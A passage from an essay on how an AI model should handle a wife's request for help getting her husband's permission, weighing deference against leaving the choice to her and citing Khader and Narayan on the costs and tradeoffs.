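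An assistant that defers and one that leaves the decision to her would give almost the same help to the wife who wants her husband's agreement. But if he refuses, the first tells her that the matter is settled, while the second asks what she wants to do now, because she asked for help with a conversation and hasn't promised to abide by his answer.

There is also a practical reason not to argue with her about the norm. Khader writes that women can have "real stakes" in an oppressive arrangement and can lose by a change meant to free them. In an example she takes from Uma Narayan, women veil partly because they live on the income of a shrine, and their visible purity attracts its visitors. Persuading one of them to unveil might cost her that income. An assistant knows even less than a visiting adviser about what a wife stands to lose. Khader's method, working out a better life together with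 the woman, needs more time and trust than one conversation allows, but an assistant can at least begin by asking.

Leaving the choice to the wife also limits what the assistant will do for other people. Suppose a mother-in-law wants help getting her son's wife to turn down the clinic job. The assistant can help her explain that she needs someone at home during the day, but it shouldn't help her hide the offer letter. If the husband wants a message telling his wife to refuse, the assistant can help him set out his worries about the children, but it shouldn't help him threaten her or claim that the law is on his side.

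### What it costs to leave the choice to her

A wife with a minute alone on a shared phone may want a yes or no to her legal question, and questions about her husband's temper could endanger her if he reads them later. The assistant can reduce these problems by answering the legal question in its first sentence and asking about safety only when something she has said suggests a risk. But it will then miss some women who are in danger and show no sign of it.

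The assistant will also help some women follow a rule that is bad for them. Suppose that 100 wives ask for help getting their husbands' agreement, and that 20 of them would be better off if somebody challenged the idea that they need it. If the assistant never challenges it, it fails all 20. If it challenges every wife, it lectures 80 women who didn't need it, and many of the 20 may stop listening as well. Asking each wife what she hopes will happen might help some of the 20 without bothering the 80 much, but nobody has measured how many.

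The company's assistant will also be harder to test. A benchmark that rewards agreement with national opinion can't clearly score an assistant that declines to say whether wives should ask, and no simple number measures how well an assistant does in private conversations. Reviewers would have to read many conversations and judge whether the help fitted the woman who asked for it, and they would sometimes disagree.

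Finally, an assistant that leaves the choice to the wife is not neutral, because the permission rule gives that decision to her husband. Treating the decision as hers rejects the rule, even if the assistant never comments on it. Some of the 600 will notice this and object, because they wanted the assistant to tell other wives to ask permission.
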